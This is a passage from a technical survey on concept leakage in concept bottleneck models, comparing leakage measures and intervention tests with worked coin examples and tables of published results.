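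Both impurity scores found no problem in the triangles-and-squares networks of Raman and colleagues, even though those networks relied on the wrong pixels. The scores compare predictions with true concept values, so they can't show which part of the image a prediction came from. Researchers still use both scores, and *Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models* (2026) describes them as an effective way to evaluate concept quality.

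### Do the scores predict what happens under intervention?

To validate CTL and ICL, Parisini and colleagues compare them with an intervention score. This score is the accuracy of a label predictor trained on the true concepts minus the accuracy of the tested model after all its concepts are corrected. It is 0 if the model uses the true concepts as well as the predictor does, and higher if it does worse.

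They trained soft and logit CBMs with different values of λ, the weight on the concept loss. These are the correlations between each leakage measure and the intervention score:

| Dataset | CTL | ICL | OIS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority task, weakly related concepts | 0.75 | 0.69 | 0.49 |
| Majority task, strongly related concepts | 0.54 | 0.51 | 0.27 |
| dSprites (flat shapes), unrelated concepts | 0.83 | 0.68 | 0.70 |
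| dSprites, related concepts | 0.67 | 0.48 | 0.55 |
| 3dshapes, unrelated concepts | 0.84 | 0.86 | 0.82 |
| 3dshapes, related concepts | 0.79 | 0.69 | 0.70 |
| CUB | 0.72 | 0.67 | 0.44 |
| HAM10K (skin lesions) | 0.49 | 0.41 | −0.06 |

CTL correlates more strongly with the intervention score than the OIS does on every dataset, although the difference on 3dshapes with unrelated concepts is tiny. Parisini and colleagues say the same of ICL, but it correlates slightly less strongly than the OIS in three of the eight rows. Based on the squared correlations, CTL accounts for between 24% and 71% of the variation in the intervention score. It is a useful guide to how a model will respond to corrections, but testing the corrections is still necessary.

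The correlations may also overstate how well the scores would rank similar models. λ affects both leakage and the response to interventions, and the values of λ in each row differ by a factor of at least 1,000. In a harder comparison, two models for the majority task had the same λ and nearly the same accuracy, but one used probabilities and the other logits. Their intervention scores were 0.000 and 0.301, and CTL and ICL correctly identified the leakier model.

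The intervention score itself also misses some leakage. Correcting both concepts of the leaky coin model lowers its accuracy from 100% to 75%. But 75% is also the highest accuracy any predictor can reach from the true values of c₁ and c₂, so the intervention score is 0. Parisini and colleagues acknowledge that good performance under intervention doesn't rule out leakage. CTL's correlation with the intervention score therefore can't show how well CTL detects the leaks that interventions miss.

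### Leakage beyond all the true concepts together

Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods*, measure how much the whole set of scores reveals about the label to someone who already knows all the true concept values:

I(y; ĉ | c) = H(y|c) − H(y|ĉ, c)

They estimate each term with a classifier. One predicts the label from the true concepts alone, and the other from the true concepts and the scores. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability a classifier gives to the correct label, and its average estimates the remaining uncertainty about the label. For the leaky coin model, the ideal losses are 0.5 bits and 0 bits, so the leakage is their difference, 0.5 bits.

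Real classifiers do worse than ideal ones, which distorts the estimate. If the first classifier's loss is too high by e₁ and the second's by e₂, the estimate is wrong by e₁ − e₂. For example, if the true leakage is 0.02 bits, e₁ is 0.01 and e₂ is 0.05, the estimate is −0.02 bits, although real leakage can't be negative. If e₁ is larger than e₂, the model looks leakier than it is. Overconfident probabilities also raise the loss, so Makonnen and colleagues rescale each classifier's probabilities to match how often it is right.

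The synthetic data used to test the measure had 500 or 2,500 input features. The first b features determined the concepts. The remaining features leaked into the scores and influenced the label, so leakage should fall as b rises. The tests covered 30 values of b, with 50 or 200 concepts, between 500 and 10,000 examples, and two levels of noise.

The estimates fell as expected in nearly every set-up. XGBoost, which combines many small decision trees, gave the most reliable results, while random forests often produced negative estimates. Makonnen and colleagues checked only the trend, so the experiment does not show that the measure's values are correct.

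Leakage estimates were lower with 200 concepts than with 50. This may be because the second classifier had 400 inputs instead of 100 and missed more of the leakage. Makonnen and colleagues suggest that more concepts reduce leakage because the model can represent the true concepts more faithfully, but a formula generated the scores in this experiment, so there was no model to learn a better representation.

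Makonnen and colleagues list their reliance on synthetic data and a basic calibration method among the study's limitations. In a preliminary test with jointly trained CBMs, also on synthetic data, estimated leakage fell as λ rose.

By definition, the measure also can't exceed H(y|c), so it is always 0 when the true concepts determine the label. It therefore can't detect any leakage on CUB with all 112 concepts, even in a model that loses accuracy when someone corrects its concepts. When the concept set is complete, it would also miss leakage that makes up for an overly simple label predictor.

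### Four leaks, four measures

The coins show how much the measures can disagree. In each row of this table, score₂ encodes the second coin, and the scores also contain the following information:

| What the scores encode | CTL | ICL | OIS | I(y; ĉ ∣ c) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score₁ encodes coins 1 and 3 | 0.156 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Score₁ encodes coins 1 and 3, and score₂ also encodes coin 3 | 0.311 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
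| Score₁ encodes coins 1 and 2 | 0.156 | 0.707 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Score₁ encodes coin 3 instead of coin 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Every measure gives 0 for at least one of these models. In the second row, ICL is 0.5 because both scores contain the third coin, even though neither contains information about the other's concept. In the third row, I(y; ĉ | c) is 0 because the copy of coin 2 in score₁ adds no information about y beyond the true concepts. That copy can still cause problems, since it remains in score₁ when someone corrects score₂.

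CTL misses the swap in the last row because coin 3 carries as much information about the majority as coin 1 does. Concept accuracy would reveal this swap, since score₁ matches the first coin only half the time, but a partial swap would be harder to notice.

### Why can a model that bypasses its concepts score near zero?

Skirzyński and colleagues computed CTL and ICL for four architectures on the robots benchmark, using the discovered concepts. The last two columns show how many points of label accuracy each model gains from corrections with true values:

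| Model | CTL | ICL | Gain, up to 1 concept | Gain, all concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ECBM | 0.0017 | 0.0000 | −1.5 | 10.3 |
| CBM | 0.0523 | 0.0124 | 5.9 | 8.1 |
| CEM | 0.0982 | 0.0240 | 2.2 | 1.8 |
| ProbCBM | 0.1084 | 0.0414 | −1.4 | 0.0 |

ECBM seems almost free of leakage, but its concept scores aren't inputs to its initial prediction, so putting label information into them would help little. Similarly, a model could report the first two coins exactly and predict the majority directly from the image. All four measures would be 0, and the model would be 100% accurate without using its concepts. A side channel can also carry label information while the named concepts remain free of leakage.

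A high score doesn't prove that the label predictor uses the leaked information, either. The measures depend on the concept scores, the true concepts and the true labels, but not on the label predictor's weights. Even if score₁ contains information about the third coin, a predictor might not use it.

On the robots, the models with lower leakage scores gain more accuracy when a person corrects every concept. This pattern does not hold when the person corrects at most one concept per robot, and those corrections make ECBM less accurate. The leakage scores come from a single training run, so smaller differences, such as that between CEM and ProbCBM, may be due to chance.

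### What if there are no concept labels?

CTL, ICL, both impurity scores and Makonnen and colleagues' measure need true concept values for the images they evaluate. Some also take a lot of computation. On CUB, the OIS needs a separate network for each of the 12,432 ordered pairs of different concepts, whereas I(y; ĉ | c) needs only two classifiers.

CBMs that score concepts with a vision-language model usually have no true concept values to check the scores against. Parisini and colleagues suggest measuring how much information these scores carry about the label, as they do for CEM vectors. This requires only the labels, but it can't separate legitimate information from leakage. If the score for "black wings" predicts the species well, it may reflect the wings or the background.

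They also suggest taking a dataset with annotated concepts, building the VLM-based model on exactly those concepts, and measuring its leakage there. This would allow a proper comparison if the annotations describe individual images. With CUB's species-wide labels, a "black wings" score that correctly drops when the wings are out of frame would count as a detection error. The result would also apply only to the annotated concepts, while the lists that language models write for these CBMs usually contain many others.

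## Which tests show whether the label predictor uses its concepts?

Leakage scores measure what information the concept scores contain, but not how the label predictor uses it. More direct tests change something in the model and check whether the predicted label responds as it should. There are six kinds of change, and each misses failures that another catches.

### Correcting concepts with true values

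The oldest test is the intervention curve, which should rise if the encoder makes mistakes and the label predictor uses the concepts. Koh and colleagues included a knee x-ray model that was likely to fail because they trained it jointly with λ = 0.01, so that label accuracy counted far more than concept accuracy. Replacing all its concepts with true values slightly increased its error.

Poor performance under correction doesn't always indicate leakage. In the earlier two-coin example, the encoder mistook heads for tails and tails for heads. Its hard scores leaked nothing, yet correcting only one coin made a right label wrong. Errors in the supposedly true values used for correction can also lower performance. Parisini and colleagues therefore go too far when they describe poor performance under correction as a sign of leakage with "perfect specificity", meaning that it always indicates leakage.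 They also say the sign has "poor sensitivity", because a model that performs well under correction may still leak. They don't use performance under correction to measure leakage in CEMs, because a leakier CEM can respond better to corrections.

A flat curve is even harder to interpret, because a model can produce one without any leakage. On the robots benchmark, Skirzyński and colleagues required the label predictor's weight on knees to be zero or higher. A practitioner might do this because robots of both types have knees. The true weight is negative, so the fitted weight became zero. Training accuracy fell only from 93.0% to 91.5%, and the constrained model was more accurate than the original before corrections, because the encoder can only guess about knees. But without this weight, correcting every concept added only 1 to 2 points, compared with about 8 for the original.

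A rising curve needs a control, because raising several concept scores at once might improve accuracy regardless of which concepts they belong to. *Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) reports such a control on ImageNet. Editing the scores of the concepts that were truly present raised accuracy from 81.74% to 87.06%, correcting 41.08% of the wrong predictions and making 2.67% of the right ones wrong. The control edited the same number of concepts per image but shuffled which concept labels went with which scores. This lowered accuracy from the original 81.74% to 81.08%, so the gain depended on editing the right concepts. The drop may have been small because the right scores stayed high enough to determine the label.

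Some corrections also nearly reveal the label. In one of that paper's examples, the model predicted "barbershop" because it gave a high score to the concept "a sign that says barbershop", although the image showed no such sign. Setting the score to 0 fixed the prediction, but the concept's name contains the class name.

### Feeding the model its own answers

Skirzyński and colleagues also use a test that supplies no new information. They round each predicted concept probability to 0 or 1, using a threshold of 0.5, and enter the result as if a person had provided it. A label predictor that uses only whether each concept is present should give the same label as before.

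The leaky three-coin model fails this test. Its scores of 0.9 and 0.6 for the first coin both become 1, and 0.4 and 0.1 both become 0. The model predicts 1 when score₁ + 0.5 × score₂ exceeds 0.75. This now happens exactly when score₁ is 1, so the prediction always equals c₁. Accuracy falls from 100% to 75%, although no concept value has changed. The model was using the difference between 0.9 and 0.6, which encoded the third coin.

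The test needs no concept annotations, which makes it especially useful for CBMs that score concepts with a VLM. It doesn't need labels either if we only count changed predictions. But a hard CBM passes automatically, because its scores are already rounded. A model that predicts the label from the image and merely displays its concepts also passes automatically, unless entering a concept value changes how it makes its prediction.

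A model can also fail the rounding test without leaking anything. Suppose the annotators recorded all three coins, but a photograph is blurred, and the encoder gives calibrated probabilities of 0.45, 0.45 and 0.95. The label predictor adds them up and predicts 1 if the total exceeds 1.5. The total is 1.85, so it predicts 1, which is right for 67% of such photographs. Rounding discards the encoder's uncertainty and gives 0, 0 and 1, so the total falls to 1 and the model predicts 0, which is right only 33% of the time. When the coins' true values replace the predicted ones, this model reaches 100% accuracy, while the leaky model stays at 75%.

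Unfamiliar inputs can cause another kind of false alarm. The scores of a label-free CBM have no fixed maximum or minimum, so Skirzyński and colleagues set a score to the 95th percentile of its training values for "present" and to the 5th for "absent". Even a score just above the threshold is therefore replaced with an extreme one, and the label predictor's training data may not include several extreme scores together. A researcher could check for this by retraining the label predictor on the replaced scores. If accuracy recovers, it had dropped only because the inputs were unfamiliar. Retraining could not raise the leaky coin model's accuracy above 75%.

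### Corrections to automatically produced concepts

Skirzyński and colleagues compared the robots benchmark's full and discovered concept sets with three automated ones. The first uses the twelve discovered concepts with labels from CLIP, the second uses concepts written by Gemini 2.5 Pro, and the third uses single words ranked by CLIP. The table shows the change in accuracy, in percentage points, after correcting concepts with each dataset's true values, averaged over correcting up to one concept, up to three, and all of them. The last three columns use a label-free CBM.

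| Model | Full | Discovered | CLIP-labeled | Gemini-written | CLIP-ranked words |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CBM | +7.4 | +6.9 | −14.7 | −7.7 | −4.8 |
| CEM | +4.6 | +2.1 | 0.0 | −0.2 | −0.2 |
| ProbCBM | +1.7 | −1.4 | −3.5 | −6.2 | −5.5 |
| ECBM | −0.2 | +3.1 | −16.3 | −16.2 | −14.3 |

With the automated sets, corrections lower accuracy for every model except the CEM on CLIP-labeled concepts, where the change is not significant. To find out why, Skirzyński and colleagues repeated the corrections on the same robots and concepts, using each model's own answers.

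They report those results only for the robots they corrected, which makes the changes look larger. Their policy picks an image only if the estimated chance that checking the concepts would change the label is more than 20%. On the coin task, it would pick the half of the images where score₁ is 0.6 or 0.4. The model's own answers would lower accuracy from 100% to 50% on those images and to 75% on all images.

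The table shows the changes for the discovered concepts, first with true labels and then with CLIP's. Both sets of labels replace the scores, so subtracting the second change from the first isolates the benefit of having the right values.

| Model | Discovered, own answers | Discovered, true values | Difference | CLIP-labeled, own answers | CLIP-labeled, true values | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
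| CBM | 0.0 | +27.7 | 27.7 | −11.3 | −14.7 | −3.4 |
| CEM | −18.0 | +9.3 | 27.3 | −3.6 | −1.0 | 2.6 |
| ProbCBM | −17.7 | −6.7 | 11.0 | −13.8 | −9.7 | 4.1 |
| ECBM | −6.0 | +3.5 | 9.5 | −44.5 | −43.2 | 1.3 |

With the discovered concepts, correct values help the CEM about as much as they help the ordinary CBM. The CEM gains less overall because it loses 18 points when its vectors are replaced. With CLIP's labels, correct values barely help any model, and nearly all of the change comes from the replacement.

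Skirzyński and colleagues conclude that models with automated concepts rely on leakage. This is plausible for the label-free CBM, although moving its scores to extreme values may account for part of the loss. ECBM, by contrast, fails because any entry, right or wrong, makes it switch from the image to its concepts. Its fall of more than 40 points shows that it had been bypassing its concepts, not that its concept scores leak.

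The label-free CBM loses 7.8 points with the Gemini-written concepts and 5.2 with the CLIP-ranked words, whether it is given the true concept values or its own answers. The true values and its answers probably agreed for almost every robot. If so, correcting with true values only repeats the own-answers test for these two concept sets.

On the automated sets, the policy selected only about 5% of robots for the CEM, because the estimated chance of a changed label rarely passed 20%. The CEM's nearly flat curve therefore doesn't show that it is robust. Either the label hardly depends on those concepts, or the encoder was so confident that the policy estimated a low chance of a correction. On the robots that the policy did select, true concept values lowered the CEM's accuracy by 1.0 to 4.1 points.

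Skirzyński and colleagues found similar results on two real datasets. One of them, Derm7pt, contains close-up images of skin lesions, with seven concepts annotated by clinicians, and the task is to detect melanoma. Correcting all seven concepts raised the accuracy of a CBM trained on the clinicians' annotations from 69.0% to 83.8%. The accuracy of a label-free CBM fell from 69.7% to 60.0% after two corrections and returned to 68.8% after seven.

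On the first 25 species of CUB, correcting ten attributes lowered the label-free CBM's accuracy from 84.8% to 83.3%, and correcting all 312 lowered it to 44.5%. The annotated CBM improved with the same values, so crowdworkers' mistakes alone are unlikely to explain the fall. But the annotated CBM's label predictor, unlike the label-free CBM's, had learned from such annotations. The CUB results come from a single training run.

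### Who makes the corrections?

Most intervention curves assume a corrector who is always right. The simulated expert and the language model that Skirzyński and colleagues used as correctors were each right about 80% of the time on the full and discovered sets. But the expert recovered 42% of the CBM's possible gain, and the language model only 11%, even though it saw a larger image than the CBM did. (Averaging their published accuracies gives slightly higher shares, about 45% and 15%.)

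The language model's average combines opposite results. Its corrections raised accuracy by 2.9 points with the discovered set and lowered it by 0.8 points with the full set. The earlier experiment with swapped answers showed that the language model's mistakes about knees explain the difference between the correctors. With the full set, swapping the correctors' answers about any other single concept changed accuracy by at most 1.2 points.

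A correction helps on average only if the corrector is right about that concept more often than the encoder is, so making more corrections can lower accuracy. With the full set, the CBM reached 88.6% accuracy when the expert corrected at most one concept per robot, but only 86.0% when the expert corrected every concept. Many of the later corrections probably replaced right values with wrong ones.

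The language model's corrections lowered accuracy most in the label-free CBM with Gemini-written concepts. With every concept corrected, accuracy fell from 72.7% to 41.1%, worse than guessing between two equally common classes. The same phrases may have had different meanings in CLIP and the language model. Overall accuracy can't distinguish a bad corrector from a bad model, so researchers need to compare the corrector's answers with the true values for each concept.

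### Setting concepts to false values

If the encoder already predicts a concept correctly, replacing its prediction with the true value changes nothing. Entering a false value can still test whether the predicted label depends on that concept.

In the earlier example, the raven's total exceeds the crow's by 2 × size − 1. For a raven with a size score of 0.9, the difference is 0.8, and the model correctly predicts "raven". Setting the size score to 0 makes the difference −1, so a model that uses the concept should predict "crow". If a side channel adds 1.5 to the difference, the model predicts "raven" with either score, which shows that the side channel outweighs the concept.

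Huang, Lai and Yue (2025), in *Concept Labels Are Not Enough*, plot curves for both true and false values on CUB, CelebA and AwA2. They compare an ordinary CBM, a CEM and their own model, which is an ordinary CBM with an extra training penalty that encourages the network's filters to form separate groups, so that the filters for one concept stay together. On CUB, their model gained almost as much accuracy from true values as the ordinary CBM did, and more than the CEM. It also lost more accuracy than the CEM when they made every concept false. Results on the other two datasets were similar.

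Huang and colleagues take the stronger response in both directions as a sign that their model bypasses its concepts less than the CEM does. They caution that the test does not directly measure leakage, and each curve comes from one training run. They also link the response to a score for how well the filters are grouped. This link is doubtful, because their model scored higher than the ordinary CBM on CUB but gained slightly less from true values.

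This test should check whether the label changes to the one that the false values imply, not just whether accuracy falls, because random damage to the scores would lower accuracy too. If a researcher reverses all of a bird's attributes at once, the result may describe a bird that doesn't exist, and we would learn little from the label predictor's response. On CUB, it would be better to replace the concept values for a photograph of a raven with the full set for a crow and check whether the model predicts "crow".

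The test can also miss leakage. Reversing c₁ in the leaky coin model reverses the prediction too, and accuracy falls to 25%. The model seems to depend entirely on its concept, because entering any hard value erases the leaked information.

### Replacing the concept set

To test for the linear bypass, a researcher replaces the concept set with irrelevant words or random strings, retrains the model and compares the accuracies. Tapli and colleagues argue that this comparison should become standard. The replacement set must be the same size as the original, because accuracy with meaningless concepts rises as more are added. The backbone, the VLM and any limit on the weights should also stay the same.

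If the meaning of the concepts matters, replacing them with random strings should reduce accuracy most of the way to chance. If accuracy drops only slightly, the original accuracy is poor evidence that the meaning matters. Tapli and colleagues' linear models kept about 97% of their above-chance accuracy with random strings. A larger drop is less conclusive, because the encoder may just score gibberish phrases less accurately.

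The test requires labels and extra training but no concept annotations, so it suits VLM-based CBMs. However, the model with random concepts has different weights, so the test assesses a way of building models rather than a particular trained model.

A label predictor can also fail this test while using only its concept scores. Suppose we replace the attributes of each of CUB's 200 species with a random code of 112 zeros and ones. An encoder that recognises the species can learn its code, and a label predictor can identify the species from the rounded scores alone. Accuracy would stay high even without a linear bypass or a side channel. The test shows whether accuracy depends on what the concepts mean, but not how label information reaches the predictor.

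### Removing or shuffling the side channel

A good intervention curve doesn't rule out heavy use of a side channel. Espinosa Zarlenga showed this with an opaque network trained on CUB. Training sometimes set some neurons in the network's second-to-last layer to the true values of 22 concepts, and the network learned to predict the species from that layer. Nothing else encouraged those neurons to match the concepts, and the layer's other neurons could carry any information. The network's intervention curve still rose. Before any correction, the chosen neurons predicted their concepts with an average AUC of about 81%, so they had partly learned them. The rising curve shows that the network can use concepts a person supplies, but not how much its ordinary predictions depend on them.

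A researcher can measure that by replacing the side channel with the same value for every image, as Debot and Marra do, and counting how many predictions change. In a CEM, they treat the "present" and "absent" vectors as the side channel, so both vectors become the same for every image and only the concept probabilities vary. In Espinosa Zarlenga's network, the equivalent test would hold the other neurons in the layer constant.

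Another option is to shuffle the side-channel values, so that each image gets those of a different image. The label predictor then receives realistic values, whereas an average may be unlike any it was trained on. But shuffling can pair concepts with side-channel values that never occur together, so both methods are worth trying.

A model can fail this test and still use its concepts. Suppose a model receives c₁ and c₂ as concepts and the third coin through a side channel, and predicts 1 when the three add up to more than 1.5. It is always right, and it uses both concepts correctly. Shuffling the third coin still changes 25% of its predictions, because the concepts alone can't determine the majority when they differ.

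Researchers can also shuffle the concepts while leaving the side channel alone, as Zabounidis and colleagues do. If accuracy hardly changes, the model doesn't need its concepts. The accuracy of this coin model would fall from 100% to 62.5%. Neither test detects leakage through the concept scores, since the leaky coin model has no side channel to remove.

When the label predictor is linear, another test is to compare its weights with those of another model. Espinosa Zarlenga compared an independently trained CBM with a model that had 500 extra neurons and was trained with simulated corrections. For each species, the two models shared an average of 4.31 of their five largest weights. Two independently trained CBMs that differed only in their random starting points shared 4.45. Without the simulated corrections, the model with extra neurons shared only 2.01 with the independently trained CBM.

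This suggests that the most important concepts were the same, but many small weights can together contribute more than a few large ones. If the inputs lie between 0 and 1, five concepts with a weight of 1 can add at most 5 to a total, while 500 neurons with a weight of 0.05 can add up to 25. The model with extra neurons was 26 points more accurate than the independent CBM at predicting species, so those neurons must have affected many of its predictions.

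### Limiting the number of concepts per decision

A model may use hundreds of concepts for each prediction but show its user only five. The simplest check, which needs only images, is to remove all but those five from the calculation and count how many predictions change. Srivastava and colleagues ran this check on CUB.

A stricter version retrains the label predictor under the limit. Researchers can plot accuracy against the number of concepts allowed, for both real and random concepts. If the real concepts are informative, their curve should be well above the random concepts' curve when the limit is low. As the results with few effective concepts showed, random concepts can still give high accuracy if the backbone already separates the classes.

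A limit also doesn't prevent a single score from carrying too much information. The leaky coin model uses only two concepts, so its explanations would be short and complete despite the leak.

### Matching failures to tests

These tests work best in combination. Suppose that replacing the encoder's graded scores with the model's own answers lowers accuracy. If replacing them with true values raises accuracy, the graded scores may contain real uncertainty about the concepts, leakage or both. If true values lower accuracy by about as much as the model's own answers do, leakage is more likely, provided that the replacement values are not too different from the scores the label predictor was trained on.

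| Failure | Tests that can detect it | Data needed |
|---|---|---|
| The concept set lacks something the task needs | Correct every concept and compare the accuracy with an opaque model's (unreliable if the model has a side channel) | True concept values and labels |
| Label information leaks through the concept scores | Enter the model's own answers, then true values | Images for the first, true concept values and labels for the second |
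| A linear encoder and label predictor bypass the concepts | Retrain with random concepts, with and without a limit on concepts per decision | Labels |
| A side channel outweighs the concepts | Fix or shuffle the side channel, or enter false concept values | Images |
| The label predictor ignores a relevant concept | Enter false values for that concept alone | Images, and knowledge of how the concept should affect the label |
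| The encoder confuses concepts, but the labels are right | Correct some of the concepts | True concept values and labels |
| The displayed concepts don't account for the prediction | Delete all the other concepts | Images |
| The corrector is wrong where the encoder needs help | Check the corrector's answers separately for each concept | True concept values |
| The encoder relies on the wrong part of the image | None of the six, only locality tests | Images with the relevant parts marked |

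## Is leakage always harmful?

Most research on leakage tries to prevent, reduce or measure it. Espinosa Zarlenga argues that some leakage is harmless and that accurate models often need it. Verghese and colleagues, including Espinosa Zarlenga, have since shown that the argument's conditions for harmless leakage don't make corrections safe.

### Three claims against leakage

The first claim, which Havasi and colleagues raised in 2022, is that leakage spoils corrections. Almudévar and colleagues add that a leaky score has no single value that stands for "present". In the leaky coin model, 0.9 and 0.6 both mean that the first coin is 1, and they differ only in what they encode about the third coin. Anyone who enters a value for the first coin therefore also unknowingly enters one for the third.

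Critics also say that leakage makes explanations misleading. Parisini and colleagues call a CBM interpretable if its output can be traced uniquely to the values of meaningful concepts. Their cancer model does not meet this definition because its score for tumour grade also encodes information about metastases. Espinosa Zarlenga finds similar claims in many other papers, including *GlanceNets* (Marconato, Passerini and Teso, 2022).

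The third claim is that leakage makes models brittle. *GlanceNets* and Parisini and colleagues raise safety concerns, and Parisini and colleagues cite evidence that leakage can help an attacker plant a backdoor, a hidden way of controlling a model's predictions. *Avoiding Leakage Poisoning* (Espinosa Zarlenga, Dominici and colleagues, 2025) studies what happens to corrections when the input is unlike the training data. Espinosa Zarlenga cites it as evidence that leakage can severely weaken corrections on such inputs.

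The raven example shows how this could happen. The raven's lead over the crow was 2 × size − 1 + r, where r came from an extra unit. Suppose r stays between −0.5 and 0.5 on ordinary photographs. Correcting the size score to 1 then always gives the raven a positive lead. But on a foggy photograph, the network might compute r = −6. Correcting the size score doesn't change r, so the raven's lead after the correction is 2 − 1 − 6 = −5.

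Espinosa Zarlenga accepts that the safety concerns are legitimate but doesn't try to answer them, on the grounds that all deep networks can learn unreliable shortcuts. That is true, but it doesn't make the problem less serious for CBMs, because a person is most likely to need corrections to work when the input is unusual.

### Do accurate models need leakage?

Espinosa Zarlenga's argument has three premises. Real concept sets are usually incomplete, so the image contains information about the label that the concepts lack. Users want accurate models, and in user studies they valued interpretability but put accuracy first. Finally, a label predictor that receives only the true concept values can't use the missing information. An accurate model must therefore leak extra information to its label predictor.

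The first premise is well supported, and the third follows from the definition of incompleteness. The second is partly a value judgement, and Almudévar and colleagues reject it. They say their minimal CBM's lower accuracy isn't a flaw, because it shows that predictions depend less on information outside the concepts.

The conclusion also depends on what counts as leakage. Espinosa Zarlenga counts side channels, whereas much of the criticism concerns information hidden in the named scores. The argument shows that extra information must reach the label predictor, but that information doesn't have to be in a named score, such as the one for "black wings". Havasi and colleagues added a side channel to their own leakage-resistant model. Almudévar and colleagues suggest adding an unnamed variable to hold the missing information and keep it out of the named scores. The two sides therefore disagree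 less about design than their papers suggest.

### Sufficiency and localisation

Espinosa Zarlenga calls leakage benign if it meets two conditions. Both assume that the representation of each concept i has a part C̄ᵢ, which a correction replaces, and a residual part Rᵢ, which it leaves unchanged. R is the set of all residual parts. In a hybrid CBM, which adds unlabeled units to the concept layer, R consists of those units.

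Sufficiency requires the residual to hold everything in the image that is relevant to the label but missing from the concepts:

I(Y; R | C) ≈ I(Y; X | C)

Localisation requires the replaceable part of each concept to add as much information about the label as the true concept does:

I(Y; C̄ᵢ | Rᵢ, Ĉ₋ᵢ) ≈ I(Y; Cᵢ | C₋ᵢ)

Here Ĉ₋ᵢ stands for the representations of all the other concepts, and C₋ᵢ for their true values.

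Suppose an image shows two fair coins, c and u, each worth 0 or 1. The annotators recorded only c, and the label is c + 10u, so it can be 0, 1, 10 or 11. A hybrid CBM has a score for c and one extra unit that always equals u. Once c is known, the image adds 1 bit about the label, and the extra unit supplies all of it, so sufficiency holds. Localisation also holds, because the score for c adds 1 bit to what the extra unit provides, which is as much as the true value of c carries. If the encoder gets c wrong, the prediction is off by 1, and correcting c fixes it.

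Espinosa Zarlenga describes benign leakage as necessary for a model to be both accurate and correctable, but localisation seems too strict, because a model can fail it and still be both. In the example of the majority of three coins, a model could have scores exactly equal to c₁ and c₂ and an extra unit equal to c₃. This model is always right, and if its encoder did make mistakes about c₁ or c₂, correcting both would always restore the right answer. Yet it fails localisation because the first coin is more informative once the third is known. The score for c₁ adds 0.5 bits of information about the majority to what c₂ and the extra unit provide, while the true c₁ adds only 0.31 bits to what c₂ provides.

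### Training with every concept corrected

To encourage benign leakage, Espinosa Zarlenga adds a term to the training loss. The model makes a second prediction for each training image, with every concept set to its true value and the residual left as the encoder computed it. The added term is the label loss on this second prediction:

L_int = average of L_label( f(c, r), y )

Here c denotes the true concepts, r is the residual and f is the label predictor. In a CBM without a residual, independent training uses this loss for the label predictor. For a concept embedding model, the extra step lengthened training by only about 10%.

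Minimising this loss also maximises sufficiency, provided that corrections change only the concept part and the label predictor is flexible enough. With the best possible label predictor, the loss equals

H(Y | C, R) = H(Y | C) − I(Y; R | C)

The data fix H(Y | C), so the model can lower the loss only by putting more of the missing information into the residual.

Localisation is harder to train for directly. Espinosa Zarlenga suggests that it develops anyway because neural networks tend to learn simple solutions. If training keeps supplying the true value of "black wings" in one place, having the label predictor read the value there is simpler than having the encoder store a second copy elsewhere. The opaque network that partly learned 22 concepts from simulated corrections supports this hypothesis.

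### The evidence on incomplete CUB

Leakage alone doesn't make corrections fail. With 22 concepts on CUB, several leaky models gained nothing from corrections or became less accurate, including a jointly trained CBM with logits, a hybrid CBM with 500 extra units, and a concept embedding model trained without random corrections. Adding the full-correction loss let all three gain accuracy from corrections. With all 112 concepts, they gained accuracy even without the loss, although less than an independently trained CBM did.

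The hybrid CBM trained with this loss, a side-channel model, identified 73.31% of the birds, compared with 47.61% for the independent CBM. Its concept scores were almost as good (an average AUC of 93.65%, compared with 93.90%). On average, it shared 4.31 of its five largest weights per species with the independent CBM. Two independent CBMs shared 4.45, and a hybrid trained without the loss shared 2.01 with the independent CBM. The results were similar for various other numbers of weights.

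Espinosa Zarlenga concludes that the hybrid model uses concepts much as the independent one does, and asks why we should call only one of them interpretable. But the overlap is weak evidence of how much the 500 extra units contribute, since their small weights can add up.

The size of a weight can also be a misleading measure of influence. Each named score lies between 0 and 1, so a weight of 2 can change a total by at most 2. The extra units have no such limit, so if one varied between −50 and 50, a weight of 0.1 could change the total by 10. A fairer comparison would multiply each weight by how much its input varies across images. Holding the extra units constant, as Debot and Marra do with side channels, would measure their influence more directly.

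Results on four other datasets were broadly similar, though training differed on one of them. That dataset has 717 types of scene and only about 20 images of each, so the extra units could memorise the training images. To prevent this, Espinosa Zarlenga randomly switched off 75% of the extra units at a time during training.

The other qualification is that leakage inside the named scores can make corrections reduce accuracy. On AwA2 with nine concepts, a jointly trained CBM with the full-correction loss and no side channel started out more accurate than the independent CBM, but its accuracy fell as corrections overwrote the leaked information. The full-correction loss works best when the extra information is stored where corrections don't overwrite it, which again favours a side channel over leaky concept scores.

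### Corrections that do unlimited harm

Verghese and colleagues define intervention harm as the average label loss after a correction minus the average loss before it. A positive value means true information made the model worse. They prove that this harm can be arbitrarily large even when localisation holds exactly and sufficiency very nearly holds.

The label c + 10u illustrates their proof. This time, the extra unit indicates whether u matches the encoder's prediction for c, rather than giving u itself, and the label predictor computes u from the two. Suppose c is 1 and u is 0, so the label is 1, but the encoder predicts 0 for c. The extra unit indicates a match, so the label predictor computes u as 0 and predicts 0, which is off by 1. A person then corrects c to 1. The extra unit still indicates a match, so the label predictor now computes u as 1 and predicts 11, which is off by 10.

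If the encoder gets c wrong 1% of the time, the correction raises the mean squared error from 0.01 to 1. If the label were c + 1000u, the error would rise to 10,000. Yet the model nearly meets both conditions. Given the true value of c, the extra unit supplies 0.92 of the missing 1 bit, and this share approaches 1 as the encoder improves. Localisation holds exactly, because it compares amounts of information regardless of what that information is about.

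The harm in this example comes from larger errors. Accuracy doesn't change, because the model gets 1% of labels wrong both before and after the correction. The harm can be unlimited only if the loss has no upper limit, as with squared error.

The theorem also contradicts Espinosa Zarlenga's original paper less than it may seem to, since that paper already said that benign leakage alone can't make a model correctable, because the response to corrections also depends on the label predictor. Verghese and colleagues add that the harm can be unlimited even when the label predictor is the best possible one for uncorrected inputs.

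### Correcting only some of the concepts

The full-correction loss trains a model for the case where someone corrects every concept. But a CBM may have hundreds of concepts, and a radiologist is more likely to check a few that look wrong. Verghese and colleagues therefore study partial correction, where some concepts have their true values and the rest are still predictions.

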